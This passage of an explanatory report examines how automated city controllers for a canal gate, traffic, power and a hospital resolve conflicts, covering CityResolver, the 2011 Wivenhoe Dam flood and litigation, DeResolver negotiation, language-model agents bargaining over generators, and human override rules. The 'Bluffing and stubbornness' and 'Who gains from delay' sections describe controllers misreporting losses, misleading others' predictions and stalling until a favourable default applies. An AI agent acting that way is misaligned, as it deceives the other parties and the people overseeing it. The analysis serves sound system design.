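A cap of 5 percent is hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that preparation fails less than 5 percent of the time, a city would need about 59 successes in a row. Drills could provide them, but a drill in dry weather doesn't test a barrier motor that is standing in water. Even if four systems each meet a 5 percent cap, the chance that at least one breaches its limit can be as high as 20 percent.

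Learned policies raise the same problem. One common method of safe reinforcement learning penalises breaches during training and raises the penalty until breaches fall, on average, to an agreed level. A policy trained this way can meet its target and still occasionally cause a severe breach, as the prepared opening does here. In another method, a separate check between the policy and the equipment replaces any action that would break a limit. The check needs a safe action to substitute, so this method also needs a rule for emergencies in which no safe action exists.

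In the 2026 reservoir design by Fu and colleagues, the safety objective adds a weighted penalty for every time step that a reservoir spends above its safe level. The penalty is the same whether the level is one centimetre or one metre too high, and a large enough gain in water supply could offset it if a designer added the objectives together. The design also sets a minimum and maximum water level. However, its equation for the water level includes normally distributed noise, which has no upper bound, so no policy can be certain to stay within those limits. A realistic guarantee would have to give a probability of staying within them.

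### Generating and checking options with CityResolver

*CityResolver* (Ma, Stankovic and Feng) replaces the fixed priority order in CityGuard, their earlier conflict detector, with a search for several workable combinations.

The search uses *integer programming*, a method for finding the best set of whole-number choices under stated constraints. Each requested action has a variable μ, which is 1 if the city accepts the action and 0 if it rejects it. Each action also has a priority weight *w*, which can change with conditions such as rush hour. The program maximises the sum of *w* × μ under three constraints:

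- If two actions contradict each other, μ₁ + μ₂ ≤ 1, so the city can accept at most one.
- If two actions depend on each other, μ₁ = μ₂, so the city accepts both or neither.
- If several actions are alternatives, their μ values add up to at most 1.

In one example, a traffic service wants seven signals on an avenue to stay green for five minutes, but would accept three minutes at the third signal. An emergency service wants three green signals on a cross street. Each emergency request has a weight of 2, and each traffic request has a weight of 1. Two of the emergency requests depend on each other, and one of those two conflicts with the third traffic request, whether it is for five minutes or three.

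The best combination drops the third traffic request and accepts everything else, for a score of 12. Ma and colleagues list two other options, which score 10 and 9, as the next best. But under their formula, dropping one more traffic request from the best option would score 11, so their list is not the true top three, although it offers a more varied choice.

CityResolver then simulates each option from the current state of the city, including predictable disturbances such as rain or a scheduled event. It checks the results against requirements written in signal temporal logic and measures violations in three ways: the largest excess, the share of time in violation, and the excess added up over time. These measures can rank options differently. For example, twelve minutes of moderately excessive noise has a smaller peak than two minutes of extreme noise but lasts six times as long. Ma and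 colleagues recommend the largest excess for strict limits, such as ambulance waiting times, and the share of time for pollution.

A person compares the options on a dashboard and picks one, or sets a rule beforehand for the software to apply. In the example, one option keeps noise, carbon monoxide and traffic delays within their limits but makes emergency vehicles wait too long for most of the period. Another keeps emergency vehicle waits within the limit but exceeds the noise and traffic limits. Given a preset rule against violating the emergency limit, the software would select the second option.

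The researchers tested five conflicts in a simulation of lower Manhattan.

| Services in conflict | Violations, no control | Violations, CityGuard | Violations, CityResolver | Emergency wait, no control (s) | Emergency wait, CityGuard (s) | Emergency wait, CityResolver (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 | 21.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
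| Traffic, parking, event | 16 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Two air-quality services, noise, event | 15 | 8 | 1 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Emergency, accident, repairs, pedestrian, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

In the first conflict, CityGuard kept the wait for emergency vehicles shorter than CityResolver did because it gave them priority. CityResolver let the wait rise to 9.8 seconds, just under the 10-second limit, and reduced carbon monoxide from 67.9 to 39.7 milligrams, just under the limit of 40. The limits allow this kind of trade-off, but it leaves very little room for forecast error.

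The SUMO traffic simulator again supplied both the city and the forecasts, so these gains would probably shrink on real streets. The tests also didn't measure how well or how quickly people choose from the dashboard. The search rewards accepting many high-priority actions, which is not the same as reducing harm, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss the best option for a particular requirement. If it missed the prepared opening at the canal, a controller might wrongly treat every option as unsafe.

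### Wivenhoe Dam: ranked objectives in a real flood

In January 2011, engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, Australia, used a manual that combined ranked objectives with limits. People made the decisions with help from computer models, so the case is a test of the rules but not of how software would have applied them.

The dam stores drinking water and holds back floods. The water supply is full when the lake reaches 67.0 metres above the national height datum, and the space above that level is for floodwater. Just above 75.7 metres, the first of three embankment sections designed to wash away gives way and releases water that operators can't control. Two large tributaries join the river below the dam, so the flow through Brisbane depends only partly on the gates.

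The manual listed five objectives in descending order of importance, as set out in the NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021):

1. Keep the dams structurally safe.
2. Give urban areas the best protection from flooding.
3. Minimise disruption to rural life.
4. Finish the flood with the lake at full supply level.
5. Minimise harm to riverside plants and animals.

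Four strategies set limits on flow, in cubic metres per second (m³/s), based on this list. Engineers estimate the combined flow downstream at Lowood and Moggill.

| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Main aim | Flow limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Up to 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | Release of 1,900 m³/s |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Move from protecting bridges to protecting the city | Natural peak flows, up to 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill |
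| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Prevent urban flooding | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Prevent the dam from failing | None |

Keeping bridges open was only the third objective, but it became the main aim at low lake levels because the first two seemed to be in little danger. This resembles ranking excesses at the canal. If engineers had instead ranked the risk of urban flooding itself, they would have had to keep the lake as empty as possible, because that risk is never exactly zero, and bridges and drinking water would never have affected their decisions.

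Jerrard (2012), in *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material*, says the lowest bridge floods at 50 m³/s, Kholo Bridge at 550 and Mt Crosby Weir at 1,900. Protecting the bridges uses up flood storage. Ignoring the tributaries, holding the release at 550 m³/s instead of 1,900 keeps about 117 million more cubic metres of water in the lake each day, about a tenth of the flood storage between 67 and 75.5 metres.

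The manual also covered cases where its limits could not be met. If natural flows alone would exceed 4,000 m³/s at Moggill, engineers had to keep the flow as low as they could, in effect minimising the excess. If the dam was in danger, W4 removed the flow limit.

### The releases of January 2011

On 2 January, engineers closed the gates after a December flood, with the lake at 67.1 metres. They declared a new flood event on the morning of 6 January and began releasing water late the next afternoon. The blogger Parisi (2012) says the lake passed 68.5 metres at 8 a.m. on 8 January. At that level, the manual required a switch from W1 to W2 or W3. The engineers released around 1,300 m³/s for most of 8 and 9 January.

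Early on 10 January, Brisbane City Council warned that the safe flow at Moggill was below the manual's figure of 4,000 m³/s. According to Jerrard, the engineers told the later inquiry that they had therefore held the flow below 3,500 m³/s until 2:30 that afternoon, when the rising lake forced them to release more. By 11 January they were making large releases to keep the dam from failing. The river flooded many homes and businesses on 11 and 12 January, and releases from Wivenhoe supplied between 39 and 51 percent of the peak flow at Moggill.

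The state government set up an inquiry within days. One of its main questions was whether the engineers had switched to strategy W3 after the lake reached 68.5 metres, as they reported in March 2011, or had stayed in W1 or moved to W2. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry's *Final report* (2012) concluded that the engineers had not complied with the manual and that the manual needed a thorough review. Claims Journal's *Australian Flood Inquiry Faults Dam Operator* (2012) reported a finding that they had used the wrong release strategy before the flooding.

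The inquiry asked Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission to investigate three engineers over their account of events, but the commission recommended no disciplinary or criminal action. According to Australian Emergency Law's *What are inquiries meant to discover* (2012), the commission found the manual inconsistent, so people relying on different definitions could reach different conclusions about when the strategy had changed. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a case study of the incident, identifies one such inconsistency in the flowchart for choosing a strategy, which left out a condition on natural peak flows that appeared in the description of W2 four pages later.

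### Two courts and one manual

The Supreme Court of New South Wales found dam engineers negligent in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a class action led by a Brisbane sports shop on behalf of thousands of flood victims. The judge concluded that the engineers had not used rainfall forecasts as the manual required and had not given dam safety and urban flooding priority over rural bridges. He described these as systemic failures, not mistakes made under pressure.

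The judge accepted three simulations by the shop's expert as examples of competent operation. In these simulations, operators kept space free for floodwater when rain was forecast, then used it to keep the largest releases from coinciding with high flows downstream. In the earliest simulation, they lowered the lake well below full supply level, accepting a risk to drinking water to make more room for the flood. The judge assigned half the liability to Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam, 30 percent to SunWater, which provided flood management services, and 20 percent to the state. SunWater and the state later settled. Neilson (2021), in *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal*, put the total compensation at almost $900 million.

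Seqwater appealed and won in 2021. The NSW Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had applied the wrong legal standard. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. Even a departure from the manual would not automatically meet that test.

The two courts agreed that forecasts had to inform the choice of strategy, but they disagreed about which forecast the engineers should have used. The trial judge read the manual as requiring a forecast of the lake's peak with no water released. The appeal judges found that engineers could take releases into account. By their calculation, releasing 1,300 m³/s for a day lowers the lake by almost a metre when it is near 68.5 metres. A lake that would peak at 69.2 metres with the gates shut might therefore peak at about 68.3 metres with them open.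 Engineers would have to use strategy W2 or W3 under the first forecast but could use W1 under the second.

The trial judge's findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on the no-release reading, and the appeal court overturned them. The appeal court didn't decide that the engineers had made the best possible releases. The simulations showed one reasonable way to run the dam, but that doesn't prove that every other way was unreasonable.

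A controller's designers would have to settle that disagreement before the storm by specifying whether the lake-level prediction includes the controller's own planned releases, which rainfall forecast it uses and how far ahead it extends. Otherwise two correct programs could apply the same limit to the same lake and choose different strategies.

### Objections to fixed limits

A small difference in a harm score can change the decision if it crosses a limit. Suppose one option causes a hospital harm of 69 and a flood harm of 45, and another causes 71 and 5. The limit of 70 rules out the second, although it causes 40 points less flood harm and only 2 points more hospital harm. An error of two points in the hospital's score could reverse the choice.

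The problem is smaller when the limit matches an abrupt change in the world. At Wivenhoe, the first embankment section washes away when the water rises above a certain level, and flood damage rises rapidly once the flow at Moggill passes about 4,000 m³/s. But the exact flow figure was open to dispute, because the council warned that the safe flow was lower.

Engineers can soften a threshold by counting harm more heavily as it nears the limit, or by using one level to start a response and a lower one to end it. W2 was a transition of this kind, but it added another set of conditions to interpret, and its wording contributed to the later confusion. Engineers also need to allow for measurement error. The NSW Court of Appeal accepted the decision to end flood operations with the lake 10 centimetres above full supply level, partly because the manual worked in steps of about 25 centimetres.

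Limits also tend to accumulate, since every organisation can name a harm it considers unacceptable. Suppose each limit rules out a random fifth of all options. With four options, the chance that none passes is 12 percent under four limits and 63 percent under ten. With ten limits, the city would therefore use the emergency rule for most decisions, so it should reserve limits for losses it would not accept in exchange for any benefit.

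A good emergency rule can prevent an authority from vetoing an option by setting too strict a limit. If the traffic authority lowered its limit from 80 to 50, the prepared opening would exceed it by 5 points and no option would meet every limit. The rule that puts the hospital first would still choose the prepared opening, with a total excess of 5, compared with 25 for opening the gate halfway and 30 for keeping it shut. The traffic authority would have to lower its limit below 25 to keep the gate shut.

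The most serious objection is that whoever sets the limits can select any of the three gate positions while appearing to make a purely technical decision about safety. Without the prepared opening, raising the hospital's limit to 90 makes full opening the only acceptable option. Raising power's limit to 65 instead makes halfway opening the only one. Raising flood's limit to 60 and power's to 70 leaves shut and halfway as the acceptable options, and shut has slightly lower weighted harm.

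The same was true of Wivenhoe's full supply level, which divided the lake between drinking water and room for floods. After the inquiry, the Queensland government studied other ways to run the dams and asked the public to comment on them. According to its *Flood mitigation studies and dam reviews*, it then selected a strategy called "Alternative Urban 3". Consultation lets people who live beside the bridges or in the flooded suburbs object to a limit before the next storm, though it can't make the limit correct.

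## Negotiation between controllers

A safety limit or a weighted sum needs a program with access to every system's harm scores, and some owners may refuse to supply theirs. A hospital might not want to disclose how full its wards are, and a company that runs traffic signals might treat its software as a trade secret. The controllers could instead exchange offers until they all accept one. Each controller judges the offers by its own scores, which it doesn't have to share.

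Bargaining may also produce plans that no controller would propose alone, such as the prepared opening, which needs actions by three of them.

### How the canal controllers could agree

Suppose the gate stays shut unless all four controllers agree to move it. The talks might go like this:

1. The flood controller proposes opening the gate fully at once. The hospital controller refuses, but would accept if it first had time to start the generators and reroute ambulances.
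2. The flood controller offers to wait. The plan now depends on the traffic controller, which would have to close the underpass and send drivers onto the detour.
3. The traffic controller refuses, because its harm would rise from 20 to 55.
4. The other three offer it something in return.

Some offers would directly reduce the harm to traffic. The power controller could keep the traffic signals on the detour running, the flood controller could pump out the underpass first once the canal falls, and the hospital could postpone non-urgent transfers. If these measures cut the harm from 55 to 45, traffic would still be 25 points worse off than with the gate shut. Compensation for those 25 points would have to take a form that doesn't depend on this storm, such as money for road crews or a promise of priority in a milder flood.

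With the weights used earlier, the other three systems gain 36.55 weighted points from the prepared opening and traffic loses 7, so they could compensate traffic and still benefit. But software can't commit a flood authority to paying a road authority. The systems' owners would have to agree on the terms and the budget beforehand.

Traffic needs compensation only because the default favours it. The table shows how the prepared opening would change each system's harm compared with three possible defaults.

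| If talks fail, the gate | Flood | Traffic | Power | Hospital | Who needs compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays shut | −48 | +35 | −55 | −30 | Traffic |
| Opens halfway | −28 | −5 | −50 | −35 | Nobody |
| Opens fully | +2 | −15 | +5 | −60 | Flood, power |

A halfway default makes agreement easiest, because every controller prefers the prepared opening to it. But talks can also fail because of a broken data link, and the half-open gate would then push the substation past its safety limit. With full opening as the default, the flood and power controllers would lose only 2 and 5 points by agreeing, and the hospital could easily compensate them. But if the talks failed for any reason, the hospital would be left with a harm of 90.

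### How DeResolver works

Yuan, Ma and colleagues designed *DeResolver*, a way for city services to negotiate over shared equipment, which they presented at a conference in 2021 and described in a longer version in 2022. They argue that a central program would need detailed knowledge of every service and would struggle to keep up as owners changed their software. They also point out that most conflicts affect a small area, so services can settle them separately. This is less true of a flood, which can affect pumps, power and roads across a city at once.

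The process has six steps:

1. The services send their intended actions to the city's operation centre, where a detector such as CityGuard looks for conflicts.
2. If the detector finds one, a randomly chosen service from those in conflict proposes an action.
3. Each of the others accepts or rejects it, and they all see the answers.
4. If all accept, the bargaining ends. Otherwise another service makes a proposal.
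5. The centre checks the agreement against the plans of services that took no part, and any new conflict leads to more bargaining.
6. If the deadline passes without agreement, the centre carries out a default action that the services don't know in advance.

One rejection blocks a proposal, but the services can keep making new ones until the deadline. In the researchers' example, three services reject green lights of 50, 30 and 10 seconds before agreeing on 15. The services don't give reasons for a rejection, so they can find the prepared opening only if someone has already put it on the list of possible actions.

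Each service learns to predict what the others will accept. A neural network studies another service's past proposals and answers, then sorts the possible settings into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A second model gives each acceptable setting a score *s*. It estimates the chance that the other service prefers setting 1 to setting 2 as:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. In tests, the network sorted more than 90 percent of settings correctly, and the second model put more than 86 percent of pairs in the right order. Frequent bargaining therefore reveals much about a service's preferences, even if the service never discloses its objectives.

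A service first proposes the setting it prefers most. When it has to concede, it concedes about as much as the smallest concession any other service made between that service's last two proposals. It accepts an offer only if it can find no alternative that would be better for itself and no worse for the proposer.

Yuan and colleagues prove that this method leads to a Pareto-optimal agreement if every service follows it and predicts the others accurately. In the proof, each service's list of acceptable settings keeps growing until the lists overlap, so the deadline must leave enough time for this to happen. The guarantee would be of little use at the canal, because keeping the gate shut is also Pareto-optimal.

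### Nine simulated traffic lights

The researchers tested DeResolver in the SUMO traffic simulator on nine traffic lights in Shenzhen, China, using vehicle routes recorded by 246 cameras. Three services negotiated the length of each light phase. One was designed to reduce waiting for vehicles, another to reduce waiting for pedestrians, and the third to reduce air pollution, with extra weight for roads near places such as hospitals and schools. The researchers mainly compared DeResolver with a priority rule that put vehicles first.

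According to the detailed results, DeResolver raised vehicle waiting by 6.8 percent and cut weighted emissions by 33.1 percent and pedestrian waiting by 12.1 percent. These figures apply only to light traffic, and the abstract swaps those for emissions and pedestrian waiting.

| | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) | Weighted emissions (kg/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, priority rule | 161.48 | 22.93 | 565.2 |
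| Light traffic, DeResolver | 172.39 | 20.15 | 378.0 |
| *Change* | +6.8% | −12.1% | −33.1% |
| Heavy traffic, priority rule | 300.56 | 33.75 | 3,085.2 |
| Heavy traffic, DeResolver | 412.59 | 31.11 | 1,890.3 |
| *Change* | +37.3% | −7.8% | −38.7% |
| Heavy traffic, central program with full knowledge | 381.96 | 29.01 | 1,701.7 |

During rush hour, bargaining made the average vehicle wait almost two minutes longer. In heavy traffic, a central program that had access to all three services' private values did better than bargaining on every measure, so keeping those values private led to worse results for all three services.

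Prediction cut vehicle waiting by 58.5 percent compared with having the vehicle service propose its preferred settings in order. The services had learned from repeated bargaining over 15 days of simulated traffic. A flood gate might cause only a few conflicts a year, so its controllers would have to learn mostly from simulated storms.

### Two language-model agents sharing generators and batteries

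*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of bargaining between two language-model agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. One agent represented a program that minimises the cost of electricity, and the other represented a program that keeps fuel and battery charge in reserve. The two programs shared two diesel generators and two batteries on a simulated power network.

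In the hour that the researchers studied, the cost agent wanted to run the generators at their full 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries at 0.3375. The reserve agent wanted the generators off and the batteries charging at 0.3375. The researchers compared three modes:

- In *bilateral negotiation*, the agents exchange offers directly.
- In *structured mediation*, a third agent collects their offers and suggests compromises.
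- In *procedural deconfliction*, a fixed program calculates the compromise.

The fixed program uses a *weighted centroid*, an average of the requested settings that gives more weight to flexible agents. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the agents' current proposals and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights, the centroid is:

*c* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Both weights are 1 in the opening round. After that, each agent's weight is:

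*w* = distance from its first proposal to the last centroid ÷ distance from its current proposal to the last centroid

An agent that halves its distance from the centroid therefore gets a weight of 2.

This reward has no effect when two controllers set a single value. Suppose they first request gate openings of 0 and 100 percent, which puts the centroid at 50. The first then moves to 40, which gives it a weight of 50 ÷ 10 = 5, and the second moves only to 90, which gives it a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. The new centroid is (5 × 40 + 1.25 × 90) ÷ 6.25, which is 50 again. The first controller's extra weight exactly offsets its larger concession, so the gate ends up half open, as it can under any averaging rule. With several devices, a controller can concede on one but not another, and the centroid can move.

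Poudel and colleagues compared the negotiation modes over 20 trials and described one randomly chosen trial of each. In the bilateral trial, the agents agreed in 5 rounds to keep the generators off and discharge the batteries at 0.099 and 0.136 megawatts. In the mediated trial, they agreed in 9 rounds. In the procedural trial, they didn't agree within the limit of 10 rounds, because the cost agent kept asking to discharge the batteries and the reserve agent kept asking to charge them. The reserve agent had gradually reduced its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02. When agreement fails in this mode, the program applies its last centroid.

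The researchers scored the average result for each agent from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Mode | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural deconfliction | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Plain average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bilateral talks reached Pareto-optimal results, but these varied widely from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that adding structure made the results more consistent and fairer, but somewhat less efficient. The average scores give little support for the claim about fairness, because the gap between the agents was 0.07 in both the bilateral and procedural modes and 0.12 with a mediator. The claim therefore depends on the spread of individual trials.

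All the trials used synthetic data for the same hour, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet negotiated for both sides. The results show how much the model's bargaining varies, but not how it would perform under other grid conditions. The published instructions also included a warning to the cost agent that it would "not be considered in the future" if it didn't reach agreement in ten rounds. An agent that knew the program would apply the last centroid in that case might have conceded less.

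### Designs for networks, smart cities and floods

Bargaining suits some conflicts better than others, as Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, explain for telecoms networks. They distinguish five types:

| Type of conflict | Suggested remedies include |
|---|---|
| No plan can satisfy both demands | Refusal, or a priority rule |
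| Goals compete by degree, such as capacity and cost | Bargaining, prices or a weighted sum |
| The result depends on which action comes first | Putting the actions in order |
| Actions on different equipment interfere | Simulation before acting |
| An action breaks a standing rule | Precedence, or turning the rule into a negotiable goal |

The canal gate involves several of these problems. Preparing before the gate opens solves the problem of what order to act in, and the controllers could bargain over how much harm to traffic remains.

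Janz and colleagues recommend setting fixed limits first, bargaining or using another method within those limits, and then testing the result in a simulator. If something still fails, the network returns to its last working configuration and alerts an operator. Restoring earlier settings works badly for a canal, because closing a gate again doesn't remove water from an underpass. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for discussion among internet engineers. It expires on 12 December 2026, isn't a standard and reports no experiment.

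*SORA-ATMAS* (2025), a preprint from universities in Pakistan and Britain, centralises decisions. Agents for weather, traffic and fire submit proposals, and a governing layer approves, restricts or denies them without bargaining. Each agent uses three language models to estimate the current risk and how far to trust its own output. The governing layer picks a model whose estimates are close to its own reference values and sends the others feedback on how far off they were.

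The models' errors fell by about 35 percent on average. Those errors were measured against the layer's own corrected values, so the drop is weak evidence that the decisions were good. The layer added less than a tenth of a second per request in tests with three agents and synthetic workloads. Its rules restrict an agent when estimated risk is high, and abnormal conditions raise that estimate, so a flood controller could face the tightest restrictions during a flood.

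*Entropy-Constrained Strategy Optimization in Urban Floods* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model agents in a simulated flood. One agent sets a strategy for the whole area, and regional agents turn it into instructions for buses and residents. The system generally outperformed fixed rules and a learned policy under three rainfall patterns, although the learned policy got slightly more travellers to their destinations in intermittent rain.

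That simulation doesn't test conflict between city systems. All its agents share one objective, a weighted sum of flood risk (0.3), congestion (0.3), cancelled trips (0.2) and failed arrivals (0.2). None represents a hospital or a power network, and none can affect the flooding, which depends only on rainfall and terrain.

### Bluffing and stubbornness

DeResolver assumes that every service is honest. Yuan and colleagues expect city regulations and monitoring to ensure this, and leave malicious services to later work. They acknowledge that selfish services might fail to agree, or might reach an agreement that benefits one and harms the others.

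Their own tests suggest that services can gain by conceding slowly. When the pedestrian and pollution services conceded more slowly than usual, pedestrian waiting fell from 20.15 to 18.23 seconds and emissions fell slightly, but vehicle waiting rose from 172.39 to 185.68 seconds. A more cautious strategy reduced vehicle waiting to 175.69 seconds but lengthened the bargaining from an average of 28 rounds to 38. With ordinary opponents and the ordinary strategy, bargaining took 18 rounds.

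At the canal, the traffic controller could report a loss of 30 weighted points instead of 7, and the others would still gain from compensating it. The others also have a reason to understate their gain. If the traffic controller reports a loss of 20 and the others report a gain of only 15, the negotiation fails even though an agreement could have left all of them better off.

A controller could also mislead the others' predictions. DeResolver assumes that a service proposes its highest-ranked settings first, so a service could open with lower-ranked ones in minor conflicts to mislead the others before a major one. Janz and colleagues warn that safeguards designed for a single round of bargaining may not hold when the same agents meet repeatedly. They cite a preprint on service markets which found that monitoring doesn't discourage cheating, but that binding commitments and separating the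 parties' roles remove the incentive to cheat. A city could also require evidence for each claimed loss, such as measured queues, but the controllers would then give up some of the privacy that made bargaining attractive.

### Who gains from delay

Bargaining can be fast. DeResolver's 18 rounds took 0.053 milliseconds of computing on a PC, and at half a second per round they would take 9 seconds. Time pressure becomes dangerous when a controller benefits if the deadline passes. In the earlier example, preparation had to start within five minutes to finish before water reached the substation. If the gate stays shut by default, the traffic controller can keep its own harm at 20 by refusing every offer for those five minutes.

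Hiding the default makes stalling riskier. If the traffic controller thinks the gate will stay shut with probability *p* and otherwise open fully, its expected harm without an agreement is:

20*p* + 70 × (1 − *p*)

This is more than 55, the traffic harm under the prepared opening, only if *p* is below 0.3, so the controller would accept the plan without compensation only if it thought a shut gate fairly unlikely. After a few failed negotiations, it would probably know the default anyway. Keeping the default secret also prevents the hospital from preparing for what the gate will do.

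Owners can avoid much of this by negotiating before a storm, as the agencies in New Orleans did in 2018 when they agreed on who runs the lakefront pumps. A standing agreement could set the compensation for closing the underpass and the conditions that trigger it. The controllers would then have only the details to settle during a storm, and the traffic controller would gain much less by refusing to agree on those.

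### People outside the talks

An agreement can suit every controller and still harm someone else. Suppose the traffic controller agrees to close the underpass if it can turn a residential street into a one-way detour. The traffic controller's harm score falls from 55 to 40 and the other controllers' scores stay the same, so all four accept. But the new traffic cuts off a private dialysis clinic that none of the controllers represents.

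Yuan and colleagues propose that each service check its own offers against the city's safety requirements and the operation centre then check the combined actions. These checks would protect the clinic only if one of the requirements covered it. In their traffic-light study, one service bargained for cleaner air on behalf of people who live beside busy roads, and emissions in light traffic were a third lower than under the priority rule. The clinic's patients would similarly need a service to bargain for them, or a safety requirement of their own, before the storm.

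## Who may act, who can override and who answers for the harm

Four controllers can agree on a plan, but one of them still has to send the order to the gate's motor. If the plan goes wrong, people will want to know who sent that order, who could have stopped it and who will pay for the damage. A city can settle these questions much more easily before a flood than during one.

### Authority over the gate

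One body can build a gate, another can operate it and a third can share the operating costs. In New Orleans, the Army Corps of Engineers built the lakefront gates, the Flood Protection Authority runs them under the 2018 agreement, and the Sewerage and Water Board pays half the operating costs.

With autonomous controllers, designers must also decide which ones can command the gate's motor. The simplest arrangement connects only the flood controller to the motor. The other three can propose a movement, object to one and be notified of it, but they can't move the gate. If all four could command the motor, the gate would follow whichever command came last.

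Staff also need a way to take over. A switch at the gate can disconnect the controller and give the motor to whoever is standing there. A city's rules for the canal gate might look like this:

| Situation | Who may move the gate | Who needs to know | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controllers agree | Flood controller | The other three controllers | The agreed plan goes ahead |
| The controllers disagree | The flood authority's duty officer | Operators of the other three systems | The flood controller applies the emergency rule |
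| Data links fail | Flood controller, using its own gauge | Drivers, through warning lights at the underpass | The gate opens at a preset water level |
| The flood controller fails | Staff at the gate | Operators, by telephone or radio | The gate stays where it is |

The last row is the weakest because a gate that stays shut lets water reach the substation. The city could keep staff at the gate during storm warnings or fit a float switch that opens it without software.

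Preset levels like the one in the third row can also coordinate the other controllers' actions with the gate. Suppose each controller can read a water gauge over its own separate link, and the canal is rising by 2 centimetres a minute. When the water reaches 3.0 metres, the traffic controller closes the underpass, and the hospital controller starts the generators and reroutes ambulances. These preparations take 30 minutes, during which the water rises by 60 centimetres. If the flood controller opens the gate at 3.6 metres, the preparations will be complete by then, even though the controllers have exchanged no messages.

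At 3 centimetres a minute, the water would reach 3.6 metres in 20 minutes, and the gate would open before the road was ready. At that rate, the two levels would have to be 90 centimetres apart. A city that sets them for the fastest plausible rise will close the road unnecessarily in some slower storms.

### Objectives before orders

Emergency services face a similar problem when several agencies have legal authority over one incident. Under the Incident Command System, which American fire agencies developed after California's 1970 wildfires, the agencies' leaders can form a *unified command*. They agree on objectives and priorities, then on a single plan, and one operations chief directs the work. Each agency keeps authority over its own staff.

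Agreeing on objectives first would help at the canal. If the four owners have decided that emergency patients must be able to reach the hospital and that the substation must stay dry, the prepared opening is the obvious plan. They may never consider it if they start by discussing gate positions.

The people in a unified command can change priorities and commit money, but a controller can do either only if its owner has allowed for it. The owners would therefore have to set the objectives before the storm and take over if those objectives did not cover what happened. A command structure also does not guarantee agreement. At Oroville, the incident commanders on site generally wanted larger releases than senior executives did, and the smaller release went ahead.

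### Whether a person can review the decision in 20 minutes

In the earlier example of a veto with a time limit, preparation took 30 minutes and water would reach the substation in 35, which left five minutes to decide. Suppose a better forecast gives 50 minutes' warning, so the decision can take 20. A duty officer who wants to consult the other three operators might need the following times, all invented:

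| Step | Separate calls (minutes) | One joint call (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulates and checks the options | 2 | 2 |
| Control room reaches the duty officer | 5 | 5 |
| Officer reads the plan and checks the gauges | 3 | 3 |
| Officer speaks to the other operators | 9 | 4 |
| Officer decides and sends the order | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 16 |

Review is possible with only four minutes to spare, and one unanswered phone call could use those up. Real decisions can take longer. At York, staff already on site took 45 minutes to open the gate after they first expected the electrics to fail, though they might have moved faster with a fixed deadline.

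The preparations are easy to reverse, so they can start at once without the scrutiny the gate needs. This gives the officer more time to consider the gate while the preparations run, with at least 30 minutes available even with the shorter warning.

The city also has to decide what happens if the officer doesn't respond. If the gate needs approval, it stays shut, for a weighted harm of 54.5. If the plan goes ahead unless the officer objects, the prepared opening takes place, for a weighted harm of 24.95. Even if the preparations failed and the hospital's harm reached 90, the total would be 36.95, although the hospital would be past its safety limit. On these numbers, the plan should proceed unless the officer objects, provided that a gauge confirms the water is rising as forecast.

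Overrides also need rules. Suppose a traffic operator sees a long queue and lifts the underpass barrier ten minutes before the flood controller is due to open the gate. The controller's confirmation that the road is closed is now out of date, so the override should automatically cancel that confirmation and make the controller check again before it opens the gate.

Operators may also lose practice as their work changes. In *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) interviewed eleven city managers in Quebec about scenarios of municipal AI. He describes a drift towards "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise automated infrastructure instead of running it. Eleven interviews about scenarios can't show how far cities have handed over control. But manual operation is the last fallback in many designs, and it depends on staff who have recently operated the equipment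 by hand.

### Which of the four controllers the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes many of its strictest duties only on *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital networks, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

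Flood defence isn't on the list, and it probably doesn't fit under "water" or "road traffic" either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret water supply as drinking water and waste water, and road traffic as surface roads, excluding waterways. Combined with the Commission's published examples, this gives the following likely positions for the canal city:

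| System | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canal gate | Outside point 2 | Neither a road nor a supply of drinking or waste water |
| Traffic signals | Inside if the AI adjusts the lights | Software that only analyses traffic flow is outside |
| Power network | Depends on the task | Supporting decisions on grid stability can be inside; forecasting demand is outside |
| Hospital generators | Probably outside | They supply one site, not the public |
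| Ambulance dispatch | Inside Annex III, under point 5 | Emergency dispatch has its own entry |

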